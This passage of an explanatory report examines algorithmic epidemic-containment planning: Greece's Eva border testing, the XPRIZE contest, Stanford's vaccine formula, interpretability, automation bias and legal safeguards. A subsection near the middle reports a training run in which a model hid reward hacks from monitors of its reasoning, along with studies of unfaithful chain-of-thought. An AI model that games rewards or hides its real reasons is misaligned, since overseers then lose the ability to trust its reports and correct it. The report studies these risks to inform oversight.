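
- the exact version tested, and how many other plans the team tried and discarded, since the best of many tends to look better than it is
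- the data available to the program on each date
- the effective sample size behind any estimate from past decisions
- the result in each outside simulator, including any in which the plan did worse than existing practice
- the levels of transmission, compliance and under-reporting at which the plan fails
- every disagreement with officials during silent running, with the reviewers' assessment

The plan should also have to beat a simple rule, such as tightening restrictions when patients with the disease fill 15% of hospital beds and relaxing them when the figure falls below 5%. The plan's apparent benefit can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose doing nothing leads to 5,000 deaths, the simple rule to 950 and the learned plan to 900, and the rule and the plan require the same number of days of closure. The plan reduces deaths by 82% compared with doing nothing, but by only about 5% compared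 with the rule.

Testers should tune the simple rule as carefully as the learned plan. One of the two methods that Iannucci and colleagues tested is itself a threshold rule, and a program searches for the best values of the three cut-offs between its four levels of restriction. A rule based on hospital occupancy reacts late, so a learned plan may have an advantage in a fast epidemic. But if the learned plan does only 5% better in one simulator and no better in others, the simple rule is the better choice, because officials need only a count of occupied beds to apply it.

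## What happened when algorithms were used in real outbreak responses?

Three cases from the COVID-19 pandemic provide evidence from real decisions, or at least from something close to them. A learning system in Greece chose which arriving travellers to test, teams in an international contest wrote programs that proposed schedules of restrictions, and a hospital system in California used a formula to decide which staff got the first vaccines. Only the contest entries were containment plans, and the organisers scored them with a prediction model, so the best real-world evidence comes from narrower decisions.

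| Case | Decision | Goal | People's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva, Greece | Which travellers to test | Find as many infected travellers as possible | Set the number of tests, decide border rules |
| XPRIZE entries | Daily level of 12 measures for 90 days | Few cases with few restrictions | Choose among the proposed schedules |
| Stanford's formula | Which staff get the first vaccine doses | Put the highest-priority staff first | Choose the formula, approve the result |

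### Eva at the Greek border

Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020 with enough tests for only about one arriving household in six. The government first planned to pick travellers at random. From 6 August to 1 November it instead used a reinforcement-learning system called Eva at all its points of entry. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues built the system with Greek epidemiologists and described it in *Nature* in 2021, in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*. (Hamsa Bastani also co-wrote the winner's-curse study discussed earlier.)

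Every household had to submit a form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving its country and region of origin and one member's age and gender. Eva grouped travellers by country, and made a region its own group when its recent results were clearly worse than the whole country's. Age and gender never improved the predictions that summer, probably because the form recorded them for only one member of each household.

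Each day the program estimated every group's infection rate from about two weeks of test results. Raw rates would have been unreliable because only about two in 1,000 tests were positive and some countries had few visitors. The program therefore blended each group's results with the average for similar countries. Suppose it added that average as 500 extra tests with one positive. A country with one positive in 20 tests has a raw rate of 5%, but the blended estimate is 2/520, or about 0.4%. For a country with 25 positives in 5,000 tests, the estimate stays close to the raw rate of 0.5% because the extra 500 tests are a small share of the total.

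Eva scored each group with an optimistic Gittins index, which rises with both the group's estimated infection rate and the uncertainty about that rate. The score included uncertainty because always testing the groups with the highest estimates would soon have left Eva without recent data on the others, and it could have missed a sudden rise in infections in a country that had looked safe. Eva assigned a test to the group with the highest score, updated that score, and repeated this until the day's tests ran out.

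Laboratories took up to two days to return results, so the program adjusted a group's score each time it assigned that group a test. It reduced its uncertainty about the group as if an average result had already come back. Without this correction, the top group's score would have stayed the same all day, and that group would have kept receiving tests.

The team also tuned the system so that every group with enough arrivals got at least 500 tests a fortnight. They describe this as roughly the number needed to tell an infection rate of 0.5% from one of 0.1%. That is optimistic, because even at the higher rate, 500 tests would find no infections about one time in 12.

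Because Eva also used tests to learn, about 40% of them went to travellers whom a program looking only for likely carriers would have skipped. As a result, the estimated infection rate among the travellers Eva tested was about 20% lower than it could have been on the day.

### How many more infections Eva found

Bastani and colleagues estimated how many infected travellers Greece would have found with the same number of tests under each of four simpler rules for choosing whom to test. One rule selects travellers at random, and the other three select more people from countries with high published figures for cases, deaths or the share of tests that are positive.

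| Rule | August–September, as a share of Eva's total | October |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 73% |
| Cases per person | 69% | 92% |
| Deaths per person | 73% | 89% |
| Share of tests positive | 80% | 87% |

In the peak season, Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as rules based on published figures would have. A press summary on Nature Asia gives "nearly twice as many" for both comparisons, which is right only for the first. Eva's lead shrank in October, when fewer people arrived and Greece could test 31% of them, up from 18%. By then, its lead over the rules based on published figures was about as large as the margins of error, which were 10 to 12 percentage points.

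Greece never tried the other rules, so these figures are estimates, but the method behind them, a form of the importance weighting described earlier, is sound. Suppose Eva tested 60% of the travellers from one country and found 12 infections. Random testing would have reached 20% of those travellers, so it would have found an estimated 12 × 20/60 = 4 infections. The team repeated this calculation for every country and day and added up the results.

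Importance weighting works much better here than for a lockdown plan, because each traveller requires only one decision and the weights don't multiply over months. Eva picked travellers at random within each group, so the team knew each traveller's probability of being tested, and border staff tested only 0.6% of arrivals on their own judgement. The tests Eva used for learning also helped, because they supplied data on travellers whom the other rules would have tested more often.

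The comparison also slightly favored the rules based on published figures, because it used data that others had later cleaned up. In late May, for example, Spain reported a large negative number of deaths for one day to correct its earlier totals.

For privacy reasons, the team didn't publish how many infected travellers Eva found. Eva chose about 5,300 travellers a day for testing. If two in every 1,000 tested positive, it would have found roughly ten infected travellers a day, or five more than random testing. The team didn't estimate how many infections inside Greece this prevented. Finding carriers at the border is a means of preventing those infections, and its value depends on what the carriers would otherwise have done.

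### From test results to border rules

Eva's estimates also helped Greece decide which countries to "grey-list". Travellers from a grey-listed country needed a negative laboratory test before arriving. Officials usually began to discuss grey-listing a country when its estimated infection rate passed 0.5%. Eva identified candidates, the national COVID-19 taskforce considered them, and the prime minister's office had to approve the decision. Greece grey-listed ten countries.

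Grey-listing a country reduced arrivals from it by about 39%, which hurt tourism. The team could have calculated the best cut-off if officials had said how many visitors they would give up to keep out one infected traveller. But Bastani and colleagues found such preferences hard to obtain, and officials wanted the flexibility to consider other factors. Even this single rule, with two measurable effects, had no agreed weights, and a national containment plan has many more effects to weigh.

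The team estimates that grey-listing countries early, rather than nine days later after published case counts had caught up, kept out additional infected travellers equal to 6.7% of the number Eva caught. This is weaker evidence than the testing results because it relies on a model to predict how many people would have come without the rule and how many of them would have been infected. The estimate also depends on the nine-day delay, which was the most common lag the team found, though the lag was one day for some countries and 16 for others.

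The team also concludes that published figures were nearly useless for identifying high-risk countries. Models that used these figures to predict whether Eva's estimate exceeded 0.5% had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.52, where 0.50 is equivalent to guessing. Adding the country's identity as an input raised the score to 0.62. But rules based on the same figures found noticeably more infected travellers than random testing did, so the figures must have contained some useful information, though much less than the border tests.

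Greece's civil protection ministry also combined Eva's estimates with travellers' itineraries to find the parts of Greece likely to receive the most infected visitors. It then sent mobile testing teams there and could impose stricter distancing rules. This is the closest Eva came to guiding a containment plan, and the Eva team didn't measure its effect.

### Evolving a plan against a predictor

The XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge asked for complete containment plans. Researchers at the technology company Cognizant had already shown one way to produce them, using one neural network to predict the epidemic and another to choose the measures. Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues (2020) call this approach evolutionary surrogate-assisted prescription in *From Prediction to Prescription*.

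The predictor learns from countries' records of cases and government measures. It takes the past 21 days of both and predicts the next day's growth in cases as

growth = (1 − g) × h

where h is the growth expected from the recent trend and g, between 0 and 1, is the reduction due to the measures. To look further ahead, it treats its own predictions as data and continues from there. The design forces g to stay level or rise whenever a measure gets stricter. This helps when data are scarce, but it also means the predictor can never learn that a measure backfires, for example because people flee a city before it locks down.

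The second network, the prescriptor, can't learn from examples because nobody knows the right answers. The researchers therefore evolve it:

1. They create a population of networks with random settings.
2. They run each network's measures through the predictor and record the predicted cases and the strictness of the measures.
3. They keep the networks with the best trade-offs, those on or near the Pareto front.
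4. They combine pairs of survivors, add small random changes, and return to step 2 with the new generation.

An official can then choose a plan from the final front.

The method depends on the accuracy of its predictor, which the team tested on the 20 countries with the most cases, from 7 to 20 May 2020. Its predictions of each country's two-week total were off by 42% on average, the lowest error of the five methods they tried. A simple linear model was off by 64%. An error of 42% after two weeks is large for a model used to evaluate plans over months, though the team calls the approach surprisingly accurate. The test also covered only the measures that governments used.

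The evolved plans relied most on closing schools and workplaces. Some also opened and closed schools in alternate weeks, which Miikkulainen and colleagues took as a hint that schools should open on fewer days. The pattern could equally be a quirk of the predictor, which was trained on records with little variation of that kind. They present the system as a proof of concept, say that the data didn't yet support specific advice to a country, and note that no government was using it.

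### The XPRIZE contest

*Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise* (Meyerson, Francon and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that ran in 2020 and 2021 and attracted 102 teams from 23 countries. In the first phase, teams wrote programs to predict cases, and in the second, programs to set 12 measures, such as school closure and mask rules, for each of 90 days in 235 countries and regions. A single region has about 10⁶²⁰ possible schedules.

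No region could follow several teams' schedules at once, so the organisers scored the 169 entries using a model that predicted case numbers. Entries scored well if they had few predicted cases for a given level of restriction. Many did better than simple but strong baselines, and different teams did best in different regions, which suggests that local knowledge helped.

After the contest, the Cognizant researchers trained a neural network to imitate each of the 169 entries, then evolved new programs from these networks. The new programs improved on about three-quarters of the trade-offs the imitations offered. They also did better than programs evolved from random networks, so the human ideas helped. Some teams with mediocre scores contributed a surprising amount to the final programs.

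The evidence doesn't support Meyerson and colleagues' conclusion that decision-makers would be likely to adopt the evolved plans. They took the levels of restriction that governments had chosen and compared which program had the fewest predicted cases at each level. An official would also care which measures made up that level. In this analysis, one step up in a public information campaign costs the same as one step up in a stay-at-home order. The researchers accept that a real user would need to set local costs, and that they haven't yet tried the system with users.

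The same predictor guided the evolution of the plans and scored them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from plans that exploit the predictor's errors, which is another case of the winner's curse. The paper's abstract describes the plans as "evaluated based on real-world data", but that data was used to build the predictor, and no region followed the plans.

A team from Valencia, Spain, won the challenge while also advising its regional government. Its models could therefore have influenced real decisions, but the prize is not evidence that they did, because the judges compared schedules only by running them through a predictor. Meyerson and colleagues say that some teams were working with local governments to inform policy. This is a much weaker claim than that a government adopted a program's schedule, or that fewer people fell ill as a result. To credit the Valencian models with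 a policy change, we would need records of what the team advised and when, records of what the government decided, and some reason to think that officials would otherwise have decided differently.

### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine used a formula to decide which staff would get its first round of about 5,000 vaccine doses. The formula was a fixed rule, far simpler than a learned containment plan. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine passes over front-line residents, fellows in initial vaccine allocation* (2020) reported that only seven doses went to its roughly 1,300 front-line residents and fellows, who are doctors in training. Some senior doctors working from home came ahead of them. One resident quoted in Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) pointed out that it was residents who put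 breathing tubes into patients.

A lottery would have given residents and fellows more doses than the algorithm did. Stanford Health Care's *COVID-19 Vaccine Media Kit* lists a workforce of more than 35,000, and drawing 5,000 names from 35,000 would have given residents and fellows about 185 doses. Counting the doses by job before releasing the list could have shown that something was wrong.

According to the same media kit, the allocation plan strictly followed federal and state directives on priority. This didn't prevent the error, because a formula still has to turn broad principles into a ranking of individual people. A reasonable-looking input can give low priority to people the plan should protect. Ranking staff by age, for example, makes sense for a disease that mainly kills the old, but it would put most doctors in training near the bottom, however many infected patients they treated.

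The people left off the list caught the mistake. The chief residents wrote to Stanford's leaders on Thursday 17 December, and residents protested at the hospital the next morning. Stanford apologised that day, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) reported. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) quotes a manager telling the protesters that "our algorithm" had clearly failed, but people had chosen the formula and approved a list with seven residents on it.

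Within a week, Stanford had a new method that gave more weight to staff members' exposure to COVID-19 in clinical settings, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020). This suggests that the first formula had given exposure too little weight. The evidence for this case consists of letters, emails, interviews and official statements. It shows who was left out, but not whether anyone caught the virus as a result.

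### Ebola in 2026

Health workers have used software at every stage of the response to the 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Etien Luc Koua, who manages health emergency intelligence for WHO in Africa, describes the tools in ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026). One system, used by 44 of the 47 countries in WHO's African region, scans news, social media and some local radio for signs of disease. Epidemic intelligence has cut the time to detect an outbreak from seven days to two. For containment, health workers use phones and tablets to record case investigations and follow up contacts, and dashboards show cases, treatment centres and border crossings.

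Forecasting may become more useful too. Gavi's *Could mobile phone data help predict where Ebola will spread next?* (November 2026) reports an analysis of the outbreak's early stages, which found that data on people's movements could help predict its spread. All these tools are used to detect, track or forecast outbreaks, not to choose containment measures.

### Why Eva's success is hard to repeat with a lockdown

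Eva selected about 5,300 travellers a day for testing over 88 days, more than 450,000 in total. A plan that set one country's restrictions each week would have involved about 12 decisions in that time. Eva also received each test result within two days, whereas a lockdown's effect takes weeks to appear in the case count and is hard to separate from the effects of other changes.

Greece could also use Eva to experiment, because an unnecessary test took some laboratory time and kept a traveller in isolation for only a day or two. It used 40% of its tests partly for learning. A government can't close a city's schools, or reopen them during a wave, mainly to find out what happens, so a program that plans lockdowns has to do most of its learning in a simulator.

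Mistakes in a lockdown plan are also harder to notice. Stanford's residents could tell without a model that the list was wrong, by comparing their own work with that of the people ahead of them, but people living under a badly designed lockdown have no similar comparison to make.

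## Can people understand a plan they did not write?

Stanford's residents could see what was wrong with the vaccine list because it ranked people they knew. An official reviewing a containment plan has to find the faults before anyone is affected, and a learned policy may consist of thousands of numbers inside a neural network. The official may need to do three different things:

- read the rule
- know why the system chose that rule over others
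- predict what the plan will do in a new situation

Being able to read a plan, predict what it will do, or explain why it was chosen doesn't guarantee being able to do the other two. "Close schools when patients with the disease fill 15% of hospital beds" is easy to read, and anyone can predict what it will do next. But the rule doesn't show why a search produced 15% rather than 10%. Nobody can read a neural network this way, yet an official who watched one respond to a few hundred simulated weeks might learn to predict it fairly well.

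### A policy that fits on a map

In *Context matters*, Probert, Lakkur and colleagues (2019) tried two ways to get a readable policy from reinforcement learning, both using simulated outbreaks of foot-and-mouth disease. Several of them had also worked on the earlier study of competing goals in Cumbria.

One way to make a plan easier to understand is to simplify what the program observes before it starts learning. The team simulated 4,001 farms with 500 cattle each. The virus spread unnoticed for 12 days, and officials then culled cattle only on infected farms for seven days. The program then chose once between culling and vaccinating the animals on every farm within 3 kilometres of an infected one. It observed only the number of infected farms and the area of the outbreak.

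The program ran 100,000 simulated outbreaks. For each combination of area and number of infected farms, it tracked how long outbreaks lasted on average after culling and after vaccination. It usually chose the measure with the better average so far, but occasionally tried the other one in case the average was misleading. Because the policy had only two inputs, the team could print all of it as a map, with the number of infected farms on one axis, the area on the other, and colours showing which measure was better.

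The map depended on how many carcasses could await disposal before culling had to pause. Almost everywhere, vaccination was better if the limit was 12,000 or less, and culling was better if it was 18,000 or more. Between those limits, the choice depended on the outbreak. On average, following the maps shortened outbreaks by 2.6 days compared with always using the same measure. The average is small because the choice made little difference in most outbreaks, although it made a large difference in a few extreme cases.

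An official could read this map in seconds and still misjudge it. Every training outbreak began on the same four farms. When the team started outbreaks on random farms instead, the policy did no better than always using one measure, and the map doesn't show this. The area also includes farms where animals are infected but not yet infectious, and officials in a real outbreak wouldn't know about all of those farms.

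Describing the map in words can also introduce errors. The paper says that, at intermediate limits, culling suits outbreaks with few infected farms for their area, but it calls these outbreaks "more densely clustered" when they would be sparser. An official who relied on that description could choose the wrong measure.

The other way is to train a complex policy and then look for patterns in what it does. Here the program received an image of all the farms and chose which to cull each day. With 30 farms, each either susceptible, infected or already culled, a table of every possible situation and action would need about 6 × 10¹⁵ entries, so the team trained a neural network. In one landscape, a pair of bridge farms joined two clusters of farms, and the outbreak started in one cluster. The network learned to cull the bridge farms early, and in 87% of 2,000 test runs it culled at least one of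 them before the virus reached that farm.

A vet can understand, question and remember the rule "cull the farms that link two clusters". But the paper reports good scores for the network, and this rule only summarises what the network does. Someone would have to test the rule separately to find out how much of the benefit it keeps. Complexity also didn't guarantee good results. On a landscape of 120 farms, the network did no better after two weeks of training than culling only infected farms.

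### Searching only among readable rules

A system called ADIOS avoids the need for translation by considering only plans that people can read. Wolpers, Ponge and Uhrmacher (2026), in *Optimizing Interventions for Agent-Based Infectious Disease Simulations*, gave it a small grammar for building rules. A rule starts with everyone in the simulation, filters them, moves from people to the groups they belong to (or back again), and ends with a measure. For example:

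everyone → people with symptoms → their schools → close for seven days

Rules can branch, so a rule could also require the same people with symptoms to isolate. The user can ban pointless combinations, such as applying the same filter twice. ADIOS generates ten random rules and tries each one in a simulation of the Saarland, a German state with about a million people. It then combines and alters the best rules to make the next ten, and stops after four rounds. The team ran it with four different goals.

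| Goal | Best rule found | Result, compared with no measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest sick days | Everyone isolates for 14 days | 0.04 sick days per person, down from 9.15 |
| Fewest lost school days | Anyone who tests positive isolates for 14 days | 0.095 lost days per student, down from 0.67 |
| Fewest lost work days | Three clauses based on positive tests, symptoms and household size | 0.14 lost days per worker, down from 1.42 |
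| Lost work days + lost school days + 2 × sick days | The whole household of anyone who tests positive isolates for 7 days, plus a clause for people over 67 | 0.35, down from 20.39 |

The rule for the first goal shows the advantage of readability. It isolates everyone, which people can object to without training in epidemiology, and their objection reveals the fault in the goal, which ignores everything except illness. A neural network with the same policy would have scored equally well, but a reviewer would have had to examine its behaviour to find the problem.

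But the wording is misleading. The simulator applies the rule again every day, so "14 days" means everyone stays in isolation for the whole year. A reviewer who doesn't know how the simulator carries out the rule can read every word and still make a wrong prediction.

The extra clause in the fourth rule does nothing. It sends people over 67 to isolate for seven days if they have symptoms and test positive, but the first clause has already isolated the same people along with their households. A minister might still present it as special protection for the elderly. The rules based on positive tests also rely on the simulator's assumption that everyone takes a perfectly accurate test every day, and the goals don't include the cost of those tests.

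A readable rule is not necessarily the best one available. The simple rule found for school days did better on two other goals than the rules that won for those goals. It led to 0.088 lost work days, compared with 0.14, and would have scored about 0.26 on the combined goal, compared with 0.35. Wolpers and colleagues say that the search can get stuck and may be little better than trying rules at random. One likely reason is that it tried only about 40 rules per goal, and a single simulation could take more than ten hours.

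*EpiWorld* provides a rough estimate of how much performance is lost by requiring a readable plan. It compares several planners, including a version of ADIOS that cut simulated hospitalisations by 33.4% in the Omicron test. Two reinforcement-learning planners cut them by 22.2% and 37.5%. ADIOS also came between these two in synthetic epidemics of COVID-19 and influenza, so it did slightly worse than one planner and better than the other. If the simulator were right, the gap of four percentage points to the better planner would still mean about 1,700 more hospitalisations over eight weeks in a state of ten million people. But the world model works with totals for each state, so this version of ADIOS could not target individual people or schools, as its grammar was designed to do.

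### What written reasons establish

Language-model agents can give reasons for their plans in plain English. In the system built by Shi and colleagues, each agent reschedules travel into its own state. In the published example, Mississippi's agent identifies New Mexico and Virginia as high-risk, admits fewer of their travellers in the early weeks, and is more lenient towards Arizona and Texas. A reviewer can check the facts in this explanation, such as whether infections in New Mexico really were high. The explanation also makes the plan easier to challenge, because an epidemiologist can dispute the argument. However, the explanation doesn't establish that the agent chose the plan for those reasons.

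*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the problem as a shortcut. Ideally, the prompt affects the written reasoning, and the reasoning then determines the answer. But a model can also go directly from the prompt to the answer, and then the reasoning may look sensible and agree with the answer without having produced it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) adds that people can rely on a model's stated reasons to predict what it will do only if those reasons include every critical cause. An explanation that is true but incomplete can therefore mislead a reviewer.

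Experiments with hints show that such omissions are common. Researchers add a hint to a question, for instance by attributing one of the answers to an authority figure, and see whether the model's answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early experiments in which hints systematically influenced models that never mentioned them. Newer models trained to reason at length mention the hints more often, but according to one result cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), they still acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

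A similar hidden influence could affect a containment agent's plan. Shi and colleagues tested their agents on data from 2020, and a language model trained on later text may have learned which states the virus hit hardest. If the prompt names the states, that knowledge could shape the plan even if the written reasons include only the case counts. An agent planning for a new pathogen would not have that knowledge.

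Reviewers can test for this by changing the inputs. *Position* (2026) describes altering the factor the model called decisive and checking whether its behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. In the Mississippi case, a reviewer could lower New Mexico's infection count in the prompt, run the agent several times, and see whether it admits New Mexico's travellers earlier. The reviewer could also replace the states' names with letters, and if that changed the plan, the written reasons had left something out. *EpiWorld* publishes an example from Ohio with the stored lesson that the agent retrieved. A reviewer could delete the lesson and run the agent again to see whether it had affected the decision.

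### A statistical account of the agents' choices

Shi and colleagues also looked for the inputs associated with strict early limits. They called a six-week plan "strict-first" if it admitted at most 30% of travellers in the first two weeks and at least 40% in the last two. They fitted a separate model, made of decision trees, to predict from the data when an agent would choose such a plan, and used Shapley values to calculate how much each input contributed to each prediction.

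A Shapley value is the average change in a prediction when one input is added, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose the tree model gives a 20% chance of a strict-first plan with no information, 50% with only the number of recovered people, 30% with only the volume of travel, and 70% with both. The number of recovered people adds 30 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 35 points. The volume of travel adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its value is 15. The two values add up to the full 50-point rise from 20% to 70%.

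For both Mississippi and Texas, the number of people who had already recovered in the agent's own state contributed most. The team concludes that agents become strict early in a cycle when their state has already had a lot of transmission. But the number of recovered people rises throughout an epidemic, so it also indicates the date. Agents that simply became stricter over time could produce the same result.

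The Shapley values describe the tree model, which imitates the agents' choices but doesn't reproduce how they made them. The values don't depend on the agents' own explanations, and they can reveal a pattern across many decisions that no single explanation would show. To test whether the number of recovered people causes strict plans, someone would still have to change only that number in the prompt.

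### Training can make the reasons less informative

If a planner's reasons include something unacceptable, such as cutting tests to lower the case count, its developers may be tempted to penalise those reasons during training. Google examined the effect of scoring a model's written reasoning in a small training run. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon.

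During training, the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions increased by 26%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. In a comparable run where the model was scored without access to its reasoning, it kept mentioning its reward hacks about as often as before.

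This was a single run that was not part of any production model and did not involve epidemics. But the same thing could happen to a containment planner, because leaving a sentence out of the written reasons is often easier than changing the plan. A health agency that wants to use those reasons as a check should therefore ask the developer whether it ever scored them during training.

### Does a plan have to be readable?

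The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use only models that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin points out that an explanation of an opaque model is a second, simpler model. It must sometimes disagree with the original, or nobody would need the original. The decision trees fitted to Shi and colleagues' agents have this weakness. Rudin also argues that a readable model can often be about as accurate as an opaque one when the inputs are meaningful quantities. *EpiWorld*'s results for ADIOS are broadly consistent with that.

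The philosopher Alex John London took the opposite side the same year in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, concluding that evidence of reliable results matters more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. Many other treatments had a convincing theory behind them but turned out to be useless or harmful. On this view, a government could reasonably adopt a containment plan that people do not understand if it had worked reliably in careful tests.

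The argument is sound for medicines because they are tested so much. A new drug normally goes through randomised trials, often with hundreds or thousands of patients, before doctors can prescribe it widely. The next patient will resemble the people in the trial, the pill will be the same, and a doctor can stop the treatment if it goes wrong. Lithium's mechanism is unknown, for example, but its results are known. An opaque containment plan has usually been tested only in simulations, and the next epidemic may involve a different pathogen, so the plan's results are unknown as well as its mechanism.

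London's argument works better for narrow decisions that come up often, such as Eva's choice of travellers to test. Greece could have judged Eva by its results even if nobody had understood its scoring formula.

Readability doesn't replace testing either. The foot-and-mouth map was readable, but it lost its advantage when outbreaks began on different farms. A readable rule lets people use knowledge that the simulator lacks. A head teacher can object to a clause about schools, and a laboratory manager can point out that the city can't test everyone daily. That knowledge is most valuable when a plan's test results are weak, as they are for most containment plans. So at present, a government should accept an opaque plan only if its advantage over the best readable rule is large and holds up in simulators built by other teams.

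### When reviewers defer to the machine

A reviewer who can spot a bad recommendation may still accept it. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it with a simulated flying task. Some participants had a computer aid that was usually right. When it failed to warn them of a problem, they noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for participants who watched the same instruments without an aid. Many also followed the aid's wrong advice even though the instruments contradicted it.

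Expertise reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast scans with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

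Time pressure seems to make deference to AI more harmful, though the evidence is limited. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Emely Rosbach and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. AI advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon an estimate that had been right. Experts under time pressure didn't make this mistake more often, but when they did, they seemed to rely more heavily on the wrong advice.

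These experiments are an imperfect guide to how a health ministry would behave. A committee has days to decide, while a radiologist has minutes, and its members may have political reasons to reject a plan. But officials have less chance to learn when the program is unreliable, because they may never find out whether a lockdown was necessary, whereas a radiologist eventually learns whether a patient had cancer.

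Giving reviewers an explanation does not reliably solve this problem. Probert and colleagues cite a 1981 study of doctors' attitudes, which found that a computer's ability to justify its advice mattered most to whether doctors would use it. But people who are willing to use a system may still use it badly. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested explanations directly in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) and found that they made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

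Asking people to think before they see the advice works better. In *To Trust or to Think*, also from 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people choose ingredient swaps to make meals healthier. Some had to decide for themselves first, wait for the advice or ask for it. They accepted wrong advice less often than people who simply received it with an explanation, although they still accepted some. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a ministry that chose software by user ratings could easily choose the wrong one.

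Officials could follow the same order in their weekly meeting. Each member would write down a preferred level of restriction and a reason before anyone opened the program's recommendation. The group would then discuss the differences, starting with the member who disagreed most. This might take an extra hour, which is a short delay even when infections double every 12 days.

Before they need the plan, officials can also practise predicting what it will do. Suppose the plan can tighten, hold or relax restrictions, and officials predict its choice in 20 invented situations, including unusual ones such as a week with no test results. Random guessing would get about seven right. An official who gets only nine right doesn't understand the plan well enough to notice when it malfunctions, however clear its explanations seem. Each wrong prediction is worth discussing, because the plan may be at fault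 rather than the official.

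## What should stand between a plan and its use?

Officials may have a well-tested plan that they understand and still need a procedure for deciding whether to impose it on people. A government would meet seven safeguards, in roughly this order:

1. publicly chosen goals and a list of forbidden measures
2. independent review of the model and the evidence
3. a named official who decides and gives reasons
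4. limits on how long and where the plan applies
5. measured outcomes, with stopping rules fixed in advance
6. a fallback plan
7. records that allow appeals and a later inquiry

Existing law already requires parts of this list, though most of that law is older than the technology and doesn't mention it.

### Goals and forbidden measures

Before anyone trains a program, elected officials should publish its goals and the weight on each. They should also list measures the program may never propose, such as cutting tests to lower the case count or confining a single ethnic group. A penalty in the reward function can't guarantee that the program will avoid these measures. If a forbidden measure carries a penalty of 50 points but avoids infections worth 60, the program will use it. A rule in a prompt can't guarantee it either, as *EpiWorld*'s agent showed, so separate software has to block such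 proposals. That software should also record them, because a program that keeps proposing a forbidden measure probably has a faulty goal.

Much of the list comes from human-rights law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which binds the more than 170 countries that have ratified it, protects freedom of movement and assembly. United Nations guidance on COVID-19 emergency measures gives four tests for restricting such rights. A restriction must be based on clear, public law; be necessary for a permitted aim, such as public health; be proportionate, which includes being the least intrusive option that might achieve the result; and be non-discriminatory.

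The Siracusa Principles, which legal experts drafted in 1984, explain these tests in more detail. They interpret the Covenant but are not a treaty. *Human Rights Principles in Public Health Emergencies* (Friedman and Gostin, 2023) still describes them as the chief international instrument in this area, though Gostin helped to draft them. Under the text published by ICNL, a legal non-profit, a state must judge necessity on objective considerations, and people must be able to challenge the abusive use of a restriction.

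In an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, the Covenant lets a state suspend some rights altogether. Even then, according to the extracts published by the Carter Center, no measure may be more severe, last longer or cover a wider area than is strictly necessary, and the authorities must assess each one individually. The state must also justify its action under law.

### What "least restrictive" means for an optimiser

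An optimising program looks for the least restrictive plan only if someone sets the problem up that way. Suppose hospitals can cope with 1,200 admissions. Plan A closes restaurants and leads to 1,000 admissions, while plan B also closes schools and leads to 900. If the aim is to keep hospitals within capacity, both plans work, and the law favours A, the less restrictive plan. But a program whose reward function gives points for every avoided admission may select B.

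A government could reply that its aim was to prevent as many admissions as possible, which A does not do. So the legal test has little force unless officials state the aim before they see the plans, because otherwise they can choose an aim that fits whatever the program proposed.

The duty to assess measures individually is also hard to meet when a program produces a whole package, but reviewers can rerun the simulation with one measure removed at a time. Suppose the full package holds R at 0.85, and R rises to 0.93 if schools stay open. The epidemic still shrinks, so school closure looks unnecessary for stopping growth. But if true transmission is 10% higher than the model assumes, R without the closure is 1.02 and cases rise. The law doesn't specify how large a safety margin a government may claim as necessary. Officials should publish the margin they chose so a court can consider whether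 it was reasonable.

### Rules for travel and for AI

The International Health Regulations bind nearly every country, but they mainly govern measures that affect international travel and trade. A country may go beyond WHO's recommendations if its measures are no more restrictive or intrusive than reasonably available alternatives that would give adequate protection. If it refuses entry to travellers or delays them by more than 24 hours, it generally must give WHO its health reasons within 48 hours and review the measure within three months. These conditions would apply to a program's proposal to close borders, but mostly not to a proposal to close schools within a country.

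WHO's 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI for health is not binding. It recommends that people remain in control of health systems and medical decisions, that developers publish enough information about a system before it is used, and that anyone harmed by a decision based on an algorithm be able to question it and seek redress.

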